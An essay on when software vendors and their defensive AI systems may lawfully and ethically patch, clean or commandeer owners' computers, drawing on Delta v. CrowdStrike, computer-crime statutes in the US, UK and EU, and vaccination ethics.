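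But the householder would probably want to be told if the firm began sending a robot that decided for itself which walls to open. People put up with automatic updates largely because engineers review each change before release, many machines receive the same one, and a bad one usually causes trouble on some machines before it reaches the rest. An AI that examines each machine and picks an action within seconds would remove most of these protections. No one could describe the action to the owner in advance, and it would be over before the owner could object, so the power to withdraw would give the owner very little protection.

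Owners' consent must depend on the kind of act as well as its source. If the source alone were enough, their consent would cover anything Microsoft signs. By the same logic, Kaspersky's customers would have agreed to UltraAV because it came from Kaspersky, and few of them would accept that.

This allows an AI to do a good deal. When engineers release a patch that an AI drafted, they are doing the same kind of thing as with any earlier patch. Defender's vulnerability shielding probably falls within the customer's consent too, even though the AI acts alone, because its restrictions are familiar and reversible and the customer pays for a product meant to impose them. The case is harder if an AI deletes a program nobody has studied from thousands of home PCs because it judges the program to be part of a rogue AI's preparations. The AI might be right, but "updates" is a poor description of the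 deletion, and the owners have no reason to expect it.

The tool argument also depends on the company controlling the AI. If an AI used Microsoft's update channel for its own ends, it would no longer be acting for Microsoft, even though Microsoft's key had signed the files. Owners agreed to deal with a company, so whatever permission they gave would not extend to a program the company no longer controlled.

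A vendor could add a clause to its terms of service that lets its AI act. Google, for example, gives at least 30 days' notice of new Play terms and treats continued use as agreement. Judges have had to decide how far permission to use a computer extends, so a clause added this way might help in court. But the NameDrop experiment suggests that hardly any users would know about it. It would be better to ask the owner one plain question during setup: in an emergency, may the vendor's AI act before a person has reviewed the decision? The screen could list the actions the AI might take, and people who refused would still get their ordinary updates.

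### What owners would have said

When an action goes beyond what owners have agreed to, a defender may argue that they would have agreed if asked. Doctors use similar reasoning when an unconscious patient needs an operation to survive. They operate because the patient can't answer and almost anybody would say yes.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so it can't bind people as a promise does. It may still be evidence of what would be fair to them or good for them. On this reading, the surgeon is justified by the patient's interest and the fact that nobody can ask the patient, and the imagined "yes" adds little.

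That reasoning could justify some emergency hardening. Suppose a rogue AI is taking over home PCs through a flaw in a service that few people use, and a vendor can switch the service off. The vendor can't consult a billion owners within the hour. But the change is small and reversible, it protects the person whose machine it alters, and most owners would be annoyed if the vendor waited.

The argument is much weaker outside such cases. A surgeon may not give blood to a patient who carries a card refusing it. An owner who switched off automatic updates has also refused them, although the study by Wash and colleagues suggests that the setting may not reflect a real decision. A vendor that had months to ask, as Kaspersky did, cannot claim urgency.

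Owners also disagree. If 95% of a billion Windows users would accept a repair, 50 million would not, and some of those might be running equipment that the repair would stop. A vendor that sends everyone the same change knows it is overruling some people, even if it can't tell which, whereas a surgeon guesses about one patient at a time and can look for signs of what that patient wants.

Hypothetical consent is weakest when the benefit goes to someone else. Many owners might gladly lend their computers to a campaign against a rogue AI, but that does not make it acceptable to use their computers without asking, just as a hospital may not take blood from a sleeping man on the grounds that he would probably have volunteered.

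## When does a vendor's access become unlawful?

A vendor's access can become unlawful when the vendor accesses something, or does something, that the owner's permission doesn't cover. This permission, called *authorisation*, is what makes access to a computer lawful, and vendors start with it because the owner has accepted their terms. Without it, the same commands can be a crime. For example, a burglar who repairs a laptop commits a computer crime even if he types exactly what a technician would have typed at the owner's request.

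### Entering a computer and damaging it

Two offences in the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, matter most to a vendor. The first is obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The second is intentionally causing damage without authorisation by sending a program, code or command. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, which includes deleting a file. A vendor could commit the second offence even on a machine it was authorised to access.

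The Supreme Court narrowed the first offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. His job entitled him to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The test was whether he was entitled to access that part of the computer at all, whatever his reason.

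This helps any company with broad access. If a security agent may read every file on a laptop, its maker probably doesn't commit the access offence by reading them for a purpose the customer dislikes. But the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies count too. If a contract forbids a vendor to open a certain folder, opening it might therefore be an access offence or only a breach of contract.

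*Van Buren* offers vendors less protection against charges of causing damage. Michael Thomas managed computer systems for a Texas company, and after it fired a colleague he deleted more than 600 files, disabled the backups and resigned. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, so he could not have acted without authorisation. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because his permission to delete files for maintenance did not cover this damage. By the same reasoning, an antivirus company's permission to delete malware does not give it general permission to delete files.

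The requirement that damage be intentional protects vendors who make mistakes, such as releasing a patch that crashes a hospital's computers. The Act also punishes reckless and even accidental damage, but only by someone who had no authorisation to access the computer. Victims of some violations can sue for compensation, but Congress excluded suits over the negligent design or manufacture of software. Most American disputes about bad updates therefore fall under contract, consumer or state law.

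British law puts more weight on consent to the particular act. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 made "unauthorised modification" of computer material an offence. In 2008 a wider offence replaced it, covering any act that a person knows is unauthorised and by which they intend to impair a computer or recklessly risk impairing it. An act is unauthorised if the person isn't responsible for the computer and doesn't have consent to the act from someone who is.

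Consent of this kind can have unwritten limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to the company that had dismissed him. A company with an email address consents to receiving email, but the High Court held that this implied consent did not extend to a flood of messages sent to disrupt its system. In an older case closer to a vendor's position, Scunthorpe magistrates in 1993 convicted a software developer who used a hidden lock to disable a client's program during a payment dispute. Magistrates' decisions don't bind other courts, but this one suggests that writing the software does not entitle a developer to disable it without warning.

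### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The lawsuit that followed the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a closer parallel to a company trying to protect its customers than the cases of the angry employee and the debt collector. Delta, an American airline, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It told reporters it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* (2025). That October, Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court, putting its direct losses at more than $500 million.

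Delta Air Lines said in its complaint that it had not enabled automatic updates for CrowdStrike's agent, because it wanted to control what changed on its computers and when. The update arrived anyway, because customers could delay new versions of the agent but not yet content updates. Delta says it learned only after the outage that content updates could change how CrowdStrike's code behaved in the kernel without a new check by Microsoft, and that it would never have agreed to such a system.

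Delta also relies on its June 2022 contract with CrowdStrike. In it, CrowdStrike promised not to introduce any unauthorised "back door", or any routine designed to disable or modify Delta's data, software or equipment without permission. Delta argues that the content channel was such a back door. This reading seems strained in places, because CrowdStrike designed the update to detect attacks, not to disable Delta's systems. Whether the channel was "unauthorised" depends on what the rest of the agreement allowed, which is in dispute.

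After the outage, CrowdStrike gave its customers control over content updates. Delta Air Lines emphasizes this change in its complaint and treats it as a concession that CrowdStrike should always have asked for permission. The change is weak evidence of that, since a company may improve a product without having broken the law before. But it does show that asking was technically possible, so CrowdStrike would find it hard to argue that it couldn't protect customers quickly while letting them refuse updates.

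CrowdStrike replied that the subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to the aviation news site ch-aviation. It also argued that the case belonged in contract law. Under Georgia's economic loss rule, a company that has lost only money through a broken contract generally can't recover it by calling the breach trespass or negligence. The contract also limits what either side can claim.

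Delta recovered more slowly than other airlines, which CrowdStrike also blames on Delta's old computer systems and its refusal of help. The two companies disagree about what help CrowdStrike offered. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive said CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said its own chief executive had contacted him personally and received no response. On 25 October 2024, the day Delta sued, CrowdStrike filed its own suit blaming Delta's negligence for the number of cancellations, according to Security Management.

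On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. On gross negligence, she cited Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and a public remark by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

The trespass claim matters more for a defensive AI. Under Georgia's computer-crime statute, a person acts "without authority" by using a computer in a way that exceeds any permission its owner gave. This is broader than the test in *Van Buren*, under which access was lawful if the person was allowed into that part of the computer. The person must also know that the use is without authority. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025), Ellerbe found that Delta had sufficiently alleged a knowing intrusion,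 noting its claim that the update went "contrary to Delta's election not to receive automatic updates".

The judge has not decided whether CrowdStrike trespassed. CrowdStrike had asked her to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim. Ellerbe acknowledged this when she referred to the "indulgent standards applicable to a motion to dismiss", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025). CrowdStrike may still prove that the update setting never applied to content, and that Delta knew this or should have known.

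Ellerbe rejected Delta's fraud claim, at least as far as it concerned statements made before the June 2022 contract. Delta had already withdrawn its claims for product liability and unfair business practices. CRN reported that Delta's general arguments for damages beyond the contract's limits also failed to persuade her.

A year later, the case was still in discovery, the stage at which the two sides must hand over documents and question each other's witnesses, according to CrowdStrike's report to investors for the three months to 30 April 2026 (CrowdStrike, 2026). The case had moved to a division of the Atlanta courts that handles business disputes. CrowdStrike said it could not estimate how much it might lose.

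Delta may not recover very much. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any remaining claims in the "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity executive and lawyer, told Security Management that because of such caps, customers who win often spend more on the case than they recover. This is probably why gross negligence is so important to Delta, since Georgia courts often refuse to let a company use a contract to escape liability for it.

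Passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, have had less success in court. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025, ruling that the federal law deregulating airlines barred it. According to CrowdStrike, an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. That ground would not protect a vendor whose update stopped a hospital or a factory, so the dismissal is little guide to how courts would treat bystanders in general.

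Suppose an AI at a security company detects a rogue AI spreading through a flaw and sends emergency content to every customer, including those who have chosen to wait. On Delta's theory, the company has trespassed on the machines of those who chose to wait, despite its good intentions. A customer whose computers survived would have little reason to sue. But the AI has to act before anyone knows whether the content works, and the customers who chose to wait probably have the most fragile systems.

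### When the owner pressed "install"

CrowdStrike sent its update to a customer that says it had refused, whereas in the better-known consumer cases, owners accepted an update without knowing everything it would do.

In January 2017 Apple released an update that reduced sudden shutdowns in iPhones with worn batteries. The update limited how hard the processor could work, which made some phones noticeably slower. Apple explained the slowdown only that December, after owners and an independent software developer had published speed tests. By then, many owners suspected that Apple was pushing them to buy new phones. They sued in a federal court in California, and their claims included trespass and unauthorised damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

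Apple had a precedent in its favour. In 2007 another of its updates had disabled some iPhones that their owners had unlocked for use on other mobile networks. In 2010 a judge of the same California court ruled for Apple on the intrusion claims, reasoning that owners who install an update voluntarily can hardly say it was unauthorised. But Apple had publicly warned before releasing that update that it might ruin unlocked phones, so those who installed it had at least a chance to know the risk.

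iPhone owners had no similar warning in 2017. They argued that agreeing to an update did not mean agreeing to a slower phone, and Judge Edward Davila allowed their claims of damage and trespass to continue. Apple then agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million without admitting wrongdoing. The case settled before any court decided whether pressing "install" had authorised the slowdown.

A case about HP's printers raised the same question, but without the good motive. On 13 September 2016, a restriction in the *firmware* (the software built into a device) of many HP inkjet printers made them begin rejecting cartridges from rival makers. Owners had no reason to expect that printer maintenance would make their ink useless. Davila heard this case too and let parts of it go ahead. HP settled for $1.5 million and agreed not to restore the restriction on the affected models. In 2025 HP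 settled a suit over a later update. Most owners received no money, but HP agreed to let owners of certain models decline firmware that contained the restriction.

American courts have not finally decided whether an update's undisclosed effects make a vendor's access unlawful. The ruling for the vendor involved an effect it had disclosed, and the cases about undisclosed effects ended in settlements. A cautious lawyer would tell a defensive AI's operator to describe what an update does, even if few people read the description. During an attack, however, a rogue AI could use a full description to find the vulnerability and exploit it on machines that haven't installed the fix.

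European regulators treated both episodes as consumer deception. France's consumer-protection authority fined Apple €25 million in 2020 for failing to tell owners that updates might slow their phones. Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million the same year, partly because buyers had not received clear information about the cartridge restrictions. Neither authority had to decide whether Apple or HP had broken into customers' devices, so their task was much easier than the American plaintiffs'.

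### Europe's rules on touching a device

Under a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, European Union countries must also punish people who, "without right", seriously hinder a computer system or delete or alter data. An act is without right if neither the owner nor another right-holder has authorised it and national law does not permit it. National law can therefore permit a compulsory update that the owner never authorised.

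Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive separately restricts even access that is nowhere near criminal. It is best known for cookie notices, but it covers storing any information on a user's device and reading any information already there. Both require consent unless they are needed solely to transmit a communication or are strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

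Installing a security patch stores information on a device, and a security agent that reports the running programs to its vendor reads information from the device. Someone who has subscribed to an antivirus service has arguably requested both. This is harder to argue for an operating system that came with the computer. Consent under Article 5(3) must also meet the standard of EU data-protection law, which requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not qualify. An update clause in a licence that users don't read would probably not qualify either.

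In 2021, EU governments tried to address this problem by proposing an exception for security updates in a planned ePrivacy Regulation. To qualify, a vendor would have had to leave the user's privacy settings alone, inform the user about each update, and let the user postpone or turn off automatic installation. The European Commission abandoned the regulation in 2025. That November it proposed a different reform, with an exception for maintaining or restoring the security of a requested service or of the device used to receive it. This wording might help a defensive AI more than the old proposal would have, since "restoring" could include some cleaning of infected devices.

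The Digital Content Directive, which has applied since 2022, covers software and digital services that a consumer buys separately from a device. The supplier must provide the updates, including security updates, that keep the product up to the promised standard. It may make further changes only if the contract gives a valid reason for them, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the supplier explains them clearly. If a change makes the product more than slightly worse, the consumer can usually end the contract within 30 days, unless the supplier lets them keep the old version.

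A phone sold with its operating system falls under a companion directive on goods, which contains a similar duty to provide updates but no matching rule about other changes. So a maker that removes a feature from a photo-editing subscription faces clearer rules than one that removes a feature from a phone.

### From permission to obligation

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of most hardware and software sold in the EU to address vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. Where automatic updates suit the product, the maker must enable them by default, install them within an appropriate time, and offer a clear and easy way to opt out. Users must also be able to postpone an update temporarily.

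The main duties apply to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027. Older products are covered only if the maker modifies them substantially, and a patch that only fixes a security flaw normally doesn't count. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including older ones.

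The maker must support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Breaking the main security requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For security patches, the Act partly replaces consent with a duty. Today a vendor that changes a customer's computer relies on the terms the customer accepted. From late 2027 it can also rely on a law that requires it to provide the patch, and it may be penalised if it doesn't. In ordinary cases the vendor will no longer need the owner's consent, at least under computer-crime law, because an act that the law requires is hardly "without right". But the Act does not repeal the older consent rule in Article 5(3), so it is still somewhat unclear how a compulsory default fits with that rule.

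Owners can still refuse automatic updates, because the lawmakers kept the opt-out. A European company in Delta's position that had opted out would have a strong argument that no duty justified the update. The lawmakers also recognised in the Act's introductory text that automatic updates may be unsuitable for professional networks, especially in industry, where a sudden change could interrupt operations. A power company may therefore still decide for itself when to patch.

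The duty also covers only vulnerabilities in the maker's own product. Where technically feasible, the maker must deliver security fixes separately from new features, which would make it harder to hide an unwelcome change in a patch. But the duty does not require Microsoft to delete someone else's program from an infected PC, let alone use the PC's processor for its own purposes.

Liability rules push vendors in the same direction. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a maker can be liable to people injured by a defective update, or by the lack of a security update that was within its control.

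British law requires less. Since April 2024, makers of many connected consumer devices have had to tell buyers how long security updates will last, but they don't have to provide any. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader whose digital content damages a consumer's device may have to repair the damage or pay compensation if reasonable care would have prevented it. The United States has no general federal duty to patch consumer software, but it does have rules for particular products, such as medical devices.

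### Deleting files and borrowing processors

Two older episodes bear on vendor acts that go beyond updating. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller had lacked the rights to the book, and it refunded the price. One student sued because the notes he had made for his schoolwork were useless without the text. Amazon settled, promising not to delete books from American customers' Kindles except in certain cases, such as when the customer consented, a court ordered it, or deletion was reasonably necessary to protect the device from harmful code.

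That last exception is close to what a defensive AI would need. But it came from a private settlement that binds one company, and it concerned harmful code in a book that Amazon itself had delivered. With a program of unknown origin on somebody's PC, the vendor might be wrong to think it harmful, and the owner might have put it there on purpose.

The closest example of a vendor borrowing its users' computing power is E-Sports Entertainment, which ran a gaming service whose anti-cheating software had deep access to players' PCs. In 2013 the software began using some of those PCs to mine bitcoin, which takes a lot of processing power and electricity. New Jersey's attorney general said the code had affected about 14,000 computers. The company blamed an employee and agreed to a $1 million settlement, most of which it would pay only if it broke the terms. Players had agreed to run the software,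 but the attorney general did not treat that as permission to use their computers for mining.

No court seems to have considered a vendor that used customers' spare capacity to defend other people. A good purpose might persuade a prosecutor not to pursue the case or a judge to reduce the penalty, but it would not by itself make the access authorised. Authorisation has to come from the owner or from the law. Police and prosecutors can sometimes get legal authorisation from a judge to remove malware, but a company acting alone can't.

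The table shows the likely legal position when a vendor acts on its own judgement, without a court order. It assumes that an AI's acts count as those of the company operating it, which no court has tested for software updates.

| Act | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch, automatic updates on | Lawful under the licence; accidental harm is mainly a contract dispute | Lawful under computer-crime law, and a duty for most new products from December 2027; the fit with Article 5(3) is unsettled | Lawful with consent from whoever is responsible for the computer |
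| Security patch after the owner has opted out | Disputed in *Delta v. CrowdStrike*; no final ruling | Probably unlawful without other permission; untested under the Cyber Resilience Act | Probably unauthorised, but a crime only if the vendor knows this and intends or recklessly risks impairment; untested |
| Removal of a feature | Safer if disclosed; whether installation authorises a hidden effect is untested at trial | Allowed for separately sold software with a valid reason and clear notice; hidden effects can bring fines | Usually allowed if the contract permits it and the product still matches its description; a covert lock-out can be a crime |
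| Deletion of malware by a security product the customer chose | Lawful within the service agreement | Lawful within the requested service | Lawful within the customer's consent |
| Deletion of other files | Can be intentional damage without authorisation; deletion on an AI's suspicion is untested | Can be illegal interference with data; deletion on an AI's suspicion is untested | Can be an offence if the vendor knows it lacks consent; deletion on an AI's suspicion is untested |
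| Use of spare computing power for others | Probably unlawful without clear consent; untested for a defensive purpose | Probably needs specific consent under Article 5(3), and may be a crime if it seriously hinders the machine; untested | Probably unauthorised access without specific consent; untested |

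## Why is hardening a machine easier to justify than cleaning or commandeering it?

Two updates can be equally lawful even though one quietly closes a hole and the other restarts a computer in the middle of a lecture. Whether a vendor ought to change a machine is a separate matter from whether it may, and it depends on at least six questions:

1. Does the act serve the machine's owner?
2. Does it match the purpose for which the owner gave access?
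3. How much private content does the vendor have to look at?
4. Can the owner undo it?
5. Who bears the cost if the vendor makes a mistake?
6. Does the vendor tell the owner?

Suppose one company makes both the operating system and the antivirus program on a translator's laptop. In March the company patches a flaw in the printing service. In April the antivirus program removes software that was stealing her passwords. In May the company starts using her processor at night to analyse suspicious files from strangers' computers, as part of a network that defends against a rogue AI.

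| Test | Patching | Removing malware | Using the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the owner | Yes | Yes, if the program really is malware | Only indirectly |
| Matches the agreed purpose | Yes | Yes, since she has an antivirus program | No |
| Private content | Almost none | Possibly a lot | None of hers |
| Can she undo it? | Usually | Yes after quarantine, often not after deletion | She can stop it, but has already paid for the electricity |
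| Cost of error | Mostly hers | Mostly hers | Mostly hers, for other people's benefit |
| Notice | An entry in the update history | Usually an alert | None, unless the company chooses to tell her |

The patch is easy to justify until she wants to undo it. She can uninstall most updates but not all, and if one breaks her translation software, she loses a day's work and probably gets no compensation. Removing malware is harder to justify because the antivirus program may have to search her clients' documents for whatever the intruder left behind. Using her processor is the hardest to justify because the work is for other people and she never agreed to it.

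The tests aren't equally important. A careful vendor can keep backups, compensate owners for its mistakes and explain its changes better. But however careful it is, using the translator's machine to do work for strangers doesn't serve her, so the vendor would need her specific agreement for that.

### What an unpatched machine can do to others

The translator's patch also protects other people, including some she has never met. An intruder who controls her laptop can send malware to her clients or add the laptop to a *botnet*, a group of hijacked computers run by one operator.

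Microsoft released an emergency patch for a Windows flaw on 23 October 2008. A month later, researchers detected Conficker, a worm that used the flaw to spread without anybody clicking on anything. *Cyberhealth and Informational Wellbeing* (Thornton, 2019), a doctoral thesis that applies public health ethics to computer networks, reports that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch two months after its release, by one security company's estimate. At its peak in 2009, Conficker had infected between 5 and 13 million machines. Its creators never did much with them, but a botnet of that size could have disrupted large parts of the internet.

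Economists call such harm an externality, because it falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it. In *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (2011), Mulligan and Schneider discussed treating security as a public good, with methods borrowed from public health. According to the National Academies' workshop record, *Software Update as a Mechanism for Resilience and Security* (2017), Mulligan later argued that such externalities justify government incentives or even penalties.

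It is less obvious that the owner has a duty to patch. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public-address system and assign each resident a day to provide the entertainment. He thought a resident who had enjoyed the broadcasts still had no duty to take a turn. George Klosko replied that benefits can create a duty if everyone can be presumed to want them, they are worth the effort of providing, and nobody can be excluded from them. National defence is his main example. Thornton thinks containing malware probably qualifies too, since power and water systems depend on networks and patching takes little effort.

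That seems right for most owners, but a duty to patch doesn't give the vendor permission to enforce it. Even Thornton says that forcing people to install the Conficker patch might have been too burdensome.

### The comparison with vaccination

Patching one laptop hardly changes the size of a botnet, just as one vaccination hardly changes the course of an epidemic. *The moral obligation to be vaccinated* argues that people should take part anyway, because a community ought to prevent serious harm if it can do so with little burden on each member, and fairness requires each member to share that burden.

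Some philosophers also defend compulsion. Jessica Flanigan compares refusing vaccination to firing a gun at random in a public place, which the state may forbid. She accepts, though, that the state must choose the least restrictive policy that works (both points are in *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination*). *Ethics of Vaccination in Childhood* lists the legal scholar Lawrence Gostin's conditions for compulsory medical procedures: voluntary measures don't work, no gentler alternative exists, the science is clear, and people face a risk they don't know about. Software usually allows a gentler alternative, which is to turn automatic updates on by default and let owners switch them off. Giubilini (2020), in *Vaccination ethics*, finds more agreement on the responsibility to vaccinate than on coercion, which some philosophers would reserve for emergencies.

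Patching is easier to require than vaccination in one respect, because it doesn't intrude on the owner's body. In other respects, the owner of a computer has more reason to object. A vaccination mandate covers a specific vaccine that has been through trials, whereas someone who accepts automatic updates accepts whatever the vendor sends next year. Governments that impose mandates answer to voters, and Britain and the United States both have schemes to compensate people injured by vaccines. Thornton mentions a similar fund for damage done by patches, which would be fair to people who take updates partly for the sake of others.

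Herd immunity also works differently for computers. Bullen, Heriot and Jamrozik (2023), in *Herd immunity, vaccination and moral obligation*, note that the term has several meanings, including the threshold at which models predict that an epidemic will decline. In the simplest model, if each case would infect R other people in a population without immunity, the epidemic shrinks once the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/R. For measles, with R at about 15, the threshold is about 93%. But the model assumes that patients soon stop being infectious. A worm on a PC keeps trying new addresses until somebody removes it, so R can become very large and the threshold can approach 100%. Patching most machines slows the worm but may not protect the unpatched ones for long.

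The best argument that patching protects third parties is that it leaves attackers with fewer machines to use. A botnet depends on numbers, and Thornton reckons that one with half a million machines is far less dangerous to infrastructure than one with 10 million. Every patch therefore helps a little, even if coverage never reaches a threshold. *There Is No Herd Immunity in the Digital World*, from the security-training company KnowBe4, warns that a hacker may need only one missed patch, but this applies to breaking into a particular company rather than building a botnet.

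### Restarts, broken software and missing features

Until 2026, Windows 11 owners could postpone updates for at most 35 days. Some then had their PCs restart during meetings or games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will allow users to indefinitely pause updates in Windows 11*. Microsoft acknowledged in *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026) that badly timed updates were one of its users' two most persistent complaints. It now lets them renew a pause as often as they like, and shut down or restart without installing anything.

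Microsoft has kept some control over updates. Its *One restart a month for Windows updates* (2026) warns that Windows will not hold updates indefinitely, and emergency fixes can still arrive outside the monthly schedule. This is a reasonable compromise, but a laptop whose owner keeps renewing the pause stays vulnerable, and other people share the risk.

Hardening can also remove a feature the owner needs. Switching off a remote-login service does no harm on a PC whose owner never uses it, but it could stop work at a small office that does. A vendor may knowingly break some customers' systems to protect the rest, as with Microsoft's 2025 Netlogon change, which threatened connections with Samba. In such cases the vendor should have to show that no narrower change would have closed the hole. HP's restriction on printer cartridges fails the first of the six tests because it mainly served HP.

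Vendors have an incentive to call a change "security" when it mostly helps them. Mulligan's example at the 2017 workshop was Sony, which sold music CDs with copy protection that gave the company a back door into customers' computers. Sony could say this protected its property, but it made the customers less secure. Mulligan also warned that if vendors use updates to downgrade products, people may distrust the update channel altogether.

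### The push to Windows 10

Something like that happened in 2015 and 2016, when Microsoft offered Windows 7 and 8.1 users a free upgrade to Windows 10. It wanted Windows 10 on a billion devices by the end of 2018, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Microsoft downloaded Windows 10 to people's PCs in advance and bundled advertisements for it with security updates, according to Trusted Reviews' *Windows 10 blatantly disregards user choice and privacy*.

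In May 2016 Microsoft redesigned the pop-up window that offered the Windows 10 upgrade. The link for declining was in small type on the fourth line and offered to "cancel scheduled upgrade", though most users had probably never scheduled one (Mackie, 2016, *Microsoft's New Windows 10 Upgrade Tactic Irks Users*). People who clicked the X to close the window, which normally means "no", had in effect agreed to the upgrade. It could also begin if they did nothing, according to Fortune's *Sneaky Microsoft Windows 10 Updates Raise Ruckus* (2016).

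Complaints about Microsoft's push to upgrade users to Windows 10 came from many places, including China (Fortune's *Chinese Users Criticize Microsoft's Push for Windows 10 Upgrade* (2016)). Members of a wildlife conservation group in the African jungle said the download, over their limited connection, could have endangered their lives if an upgrade had begun during a mission. EFF's *A Deep Dive* (2016) called some of Microsoft's tactics "downright malicious" and criticised the amount of data Windows 10 sent back to the company.

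Users had left updates on to maintain the version of Windows they already had. Installing a different operating system doesn't fit that purpose well, even if Microsoft could argue that a newer one would be safer for them. The notice led people to accept an upgrade they were trying to refuse, which was worse than giving no notice. Some angry users turned off automatic updates entirely and so stopped getting security fixes. Patching a machine also protects other people, so Microsoft's push probably weakened that protection, at least on those machines.

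### Emergency changes to mail servers

Microsoft has been more restrained in handling emergencies on Exchange, its program for running an organisation's own email servers. In March 2021, attackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, and many customers couldn't install the patches because their version was too old. Microsoft first offered a tool that applied a temporary defence with one click, then built the same defence into its antivirus program, which applied it automatically (Microsoft (2021)).

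That September Microsoft added a permanent emergency service to Exchange itself. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Emergency Mitigation service*, each server checks with Microsoft every hour for a *mitigation*, a temporary change that blocks a known attack until the administrator installs a patch. The server verifies the mitigation's signature and applies it without asking the administrator. A mitigation may filter out certain web requests or disable a vulnerable part of Exchange. The service is on by default, but administrators can turn it off or block individual mitigations.

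Mitigations can stop features from working, so Microsoft planned to reserve them for the most severe flaws, according to its *New security feature in September 2021 Cumulative Update for Exchange Server* (2021). It used one in 2022 and another in May 2026, against a flaw in the browser version of Outlook. An attacker could send an email that ran code in the victim's browser when opened. Microsoft had no patch yet, but it had already applied the mitigation wherever the service was active, according to heise online's *Microsoft Exchange*.

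The mitigation caused problems with printing calendars, displaying images inside emails and using the simplified "light" version of the site, according to Windows Report's *Exchange Server 2016 And 2019 Hit By Critical OWA Vulnerability*. These problems are minor compared with a hijacked mailbox. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-42897* (2026) lists a 29 May deadline for American federal agencies to apply the mitigation or stop using the product. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) had already advised leaving the emergency service on.

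The service does well on most of the six tests. It protects the owner, does what administrators would expect, and works even if they decline to share diagnostic data. Undoing a mitigation is possible but awkward. If an administrator reverses one without also blocking it, the service reapplies it within the hour, and some mitigations stay in place after the patch until somebody removes them by hand.

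The weakest point is how administrators are notified. When they asked whether they would hear about a new mitigation, the Exchange team pointed them to the Windows event log, according to Redmond Magazine's *Exchange Emergency Mitigation Service* (2021). A large company may have software that monitors the log, but a small firm whose emails are missing their pictures is unlikely to look there. Microsoft could easily have emailed the administrator.

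Administrators can't rely on the emergency service in place of ordinary updates. Since July 2026, servers without the June update have rejected all new mitigations, because Microsoft changed the issuer of the certificate it uses to sign them (Microsoft).

### Owners who refuse

Some owners have good reasons to refuse a patch. A hospital may control a scanner from a Windows PC that the scanner's manufacturer has tested only with certain versions of Windows. If an update breaks the connection, patients miss their scans, so the hospital may want to wait for the manufacturer's approval. A factory may have to have a safety system recertified after a change. Other owners remember the Windows 10 campaign and don't trust Microsoft to send only repairs. Thornton adds that some people fear an update will damage their computer and others can't afford the bandwidth.

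The usual reply is that refusal puts others at risk. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and many British health-service facilities had to close temporarily. In *Bad Code*, Chong compares software users to Mary Mallon, or "Typhoid Mary", the cook who infected New York households. Users can be both victims and carriers, and they are badly placed to judge the danger, so Chong thinks a country can't leave the problem to them.

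This reply is convincing in cases of neglect, but less so for a hospital that has thought about the risk. In *WannaCry's Warning*, Chesney considers how the law might distinguish reasonable delay from reckless delay, and finds it harder than it first appears. He thinks this is much less of a problem with people who simply keep using outdated systems.

The risk to others also depends on what the machine can reach. A hospital scanner's PC on a closed network can do little harm outside the hospital, so an owner who refuses a patch can remove much of that risk by isolating the machine.

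Thornton analyzes refusal using the "intervention ladder" of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The ladder ranks public-health measures from doing nothing to removing all choice, and higher rungs need stronger justification. Automatic updates that owners can turn off are about halfway up. On the highest rungs, internet providers would limit unprotected PCs to safe websites or disconnect them until their owners installed protection. Losing internet access is a severe penalty for most people, but it leaves them in control of what is on their own computers and directly addresses the danger to others.

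### When an AI chooses the settings

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for defensive AI that responds "before humans even know something is wrong". It calls for rigorous testing and privacy protection but does not discuss whether the machines' owners have agreed. The six tests give a partial answer for an AI that only hardens machines. It may reasonably act alone when attackers are exploiting a flaw, the change is narrow, and the owner can reverse it in one step. It should also respect earlier refusals and immediately report what it did.

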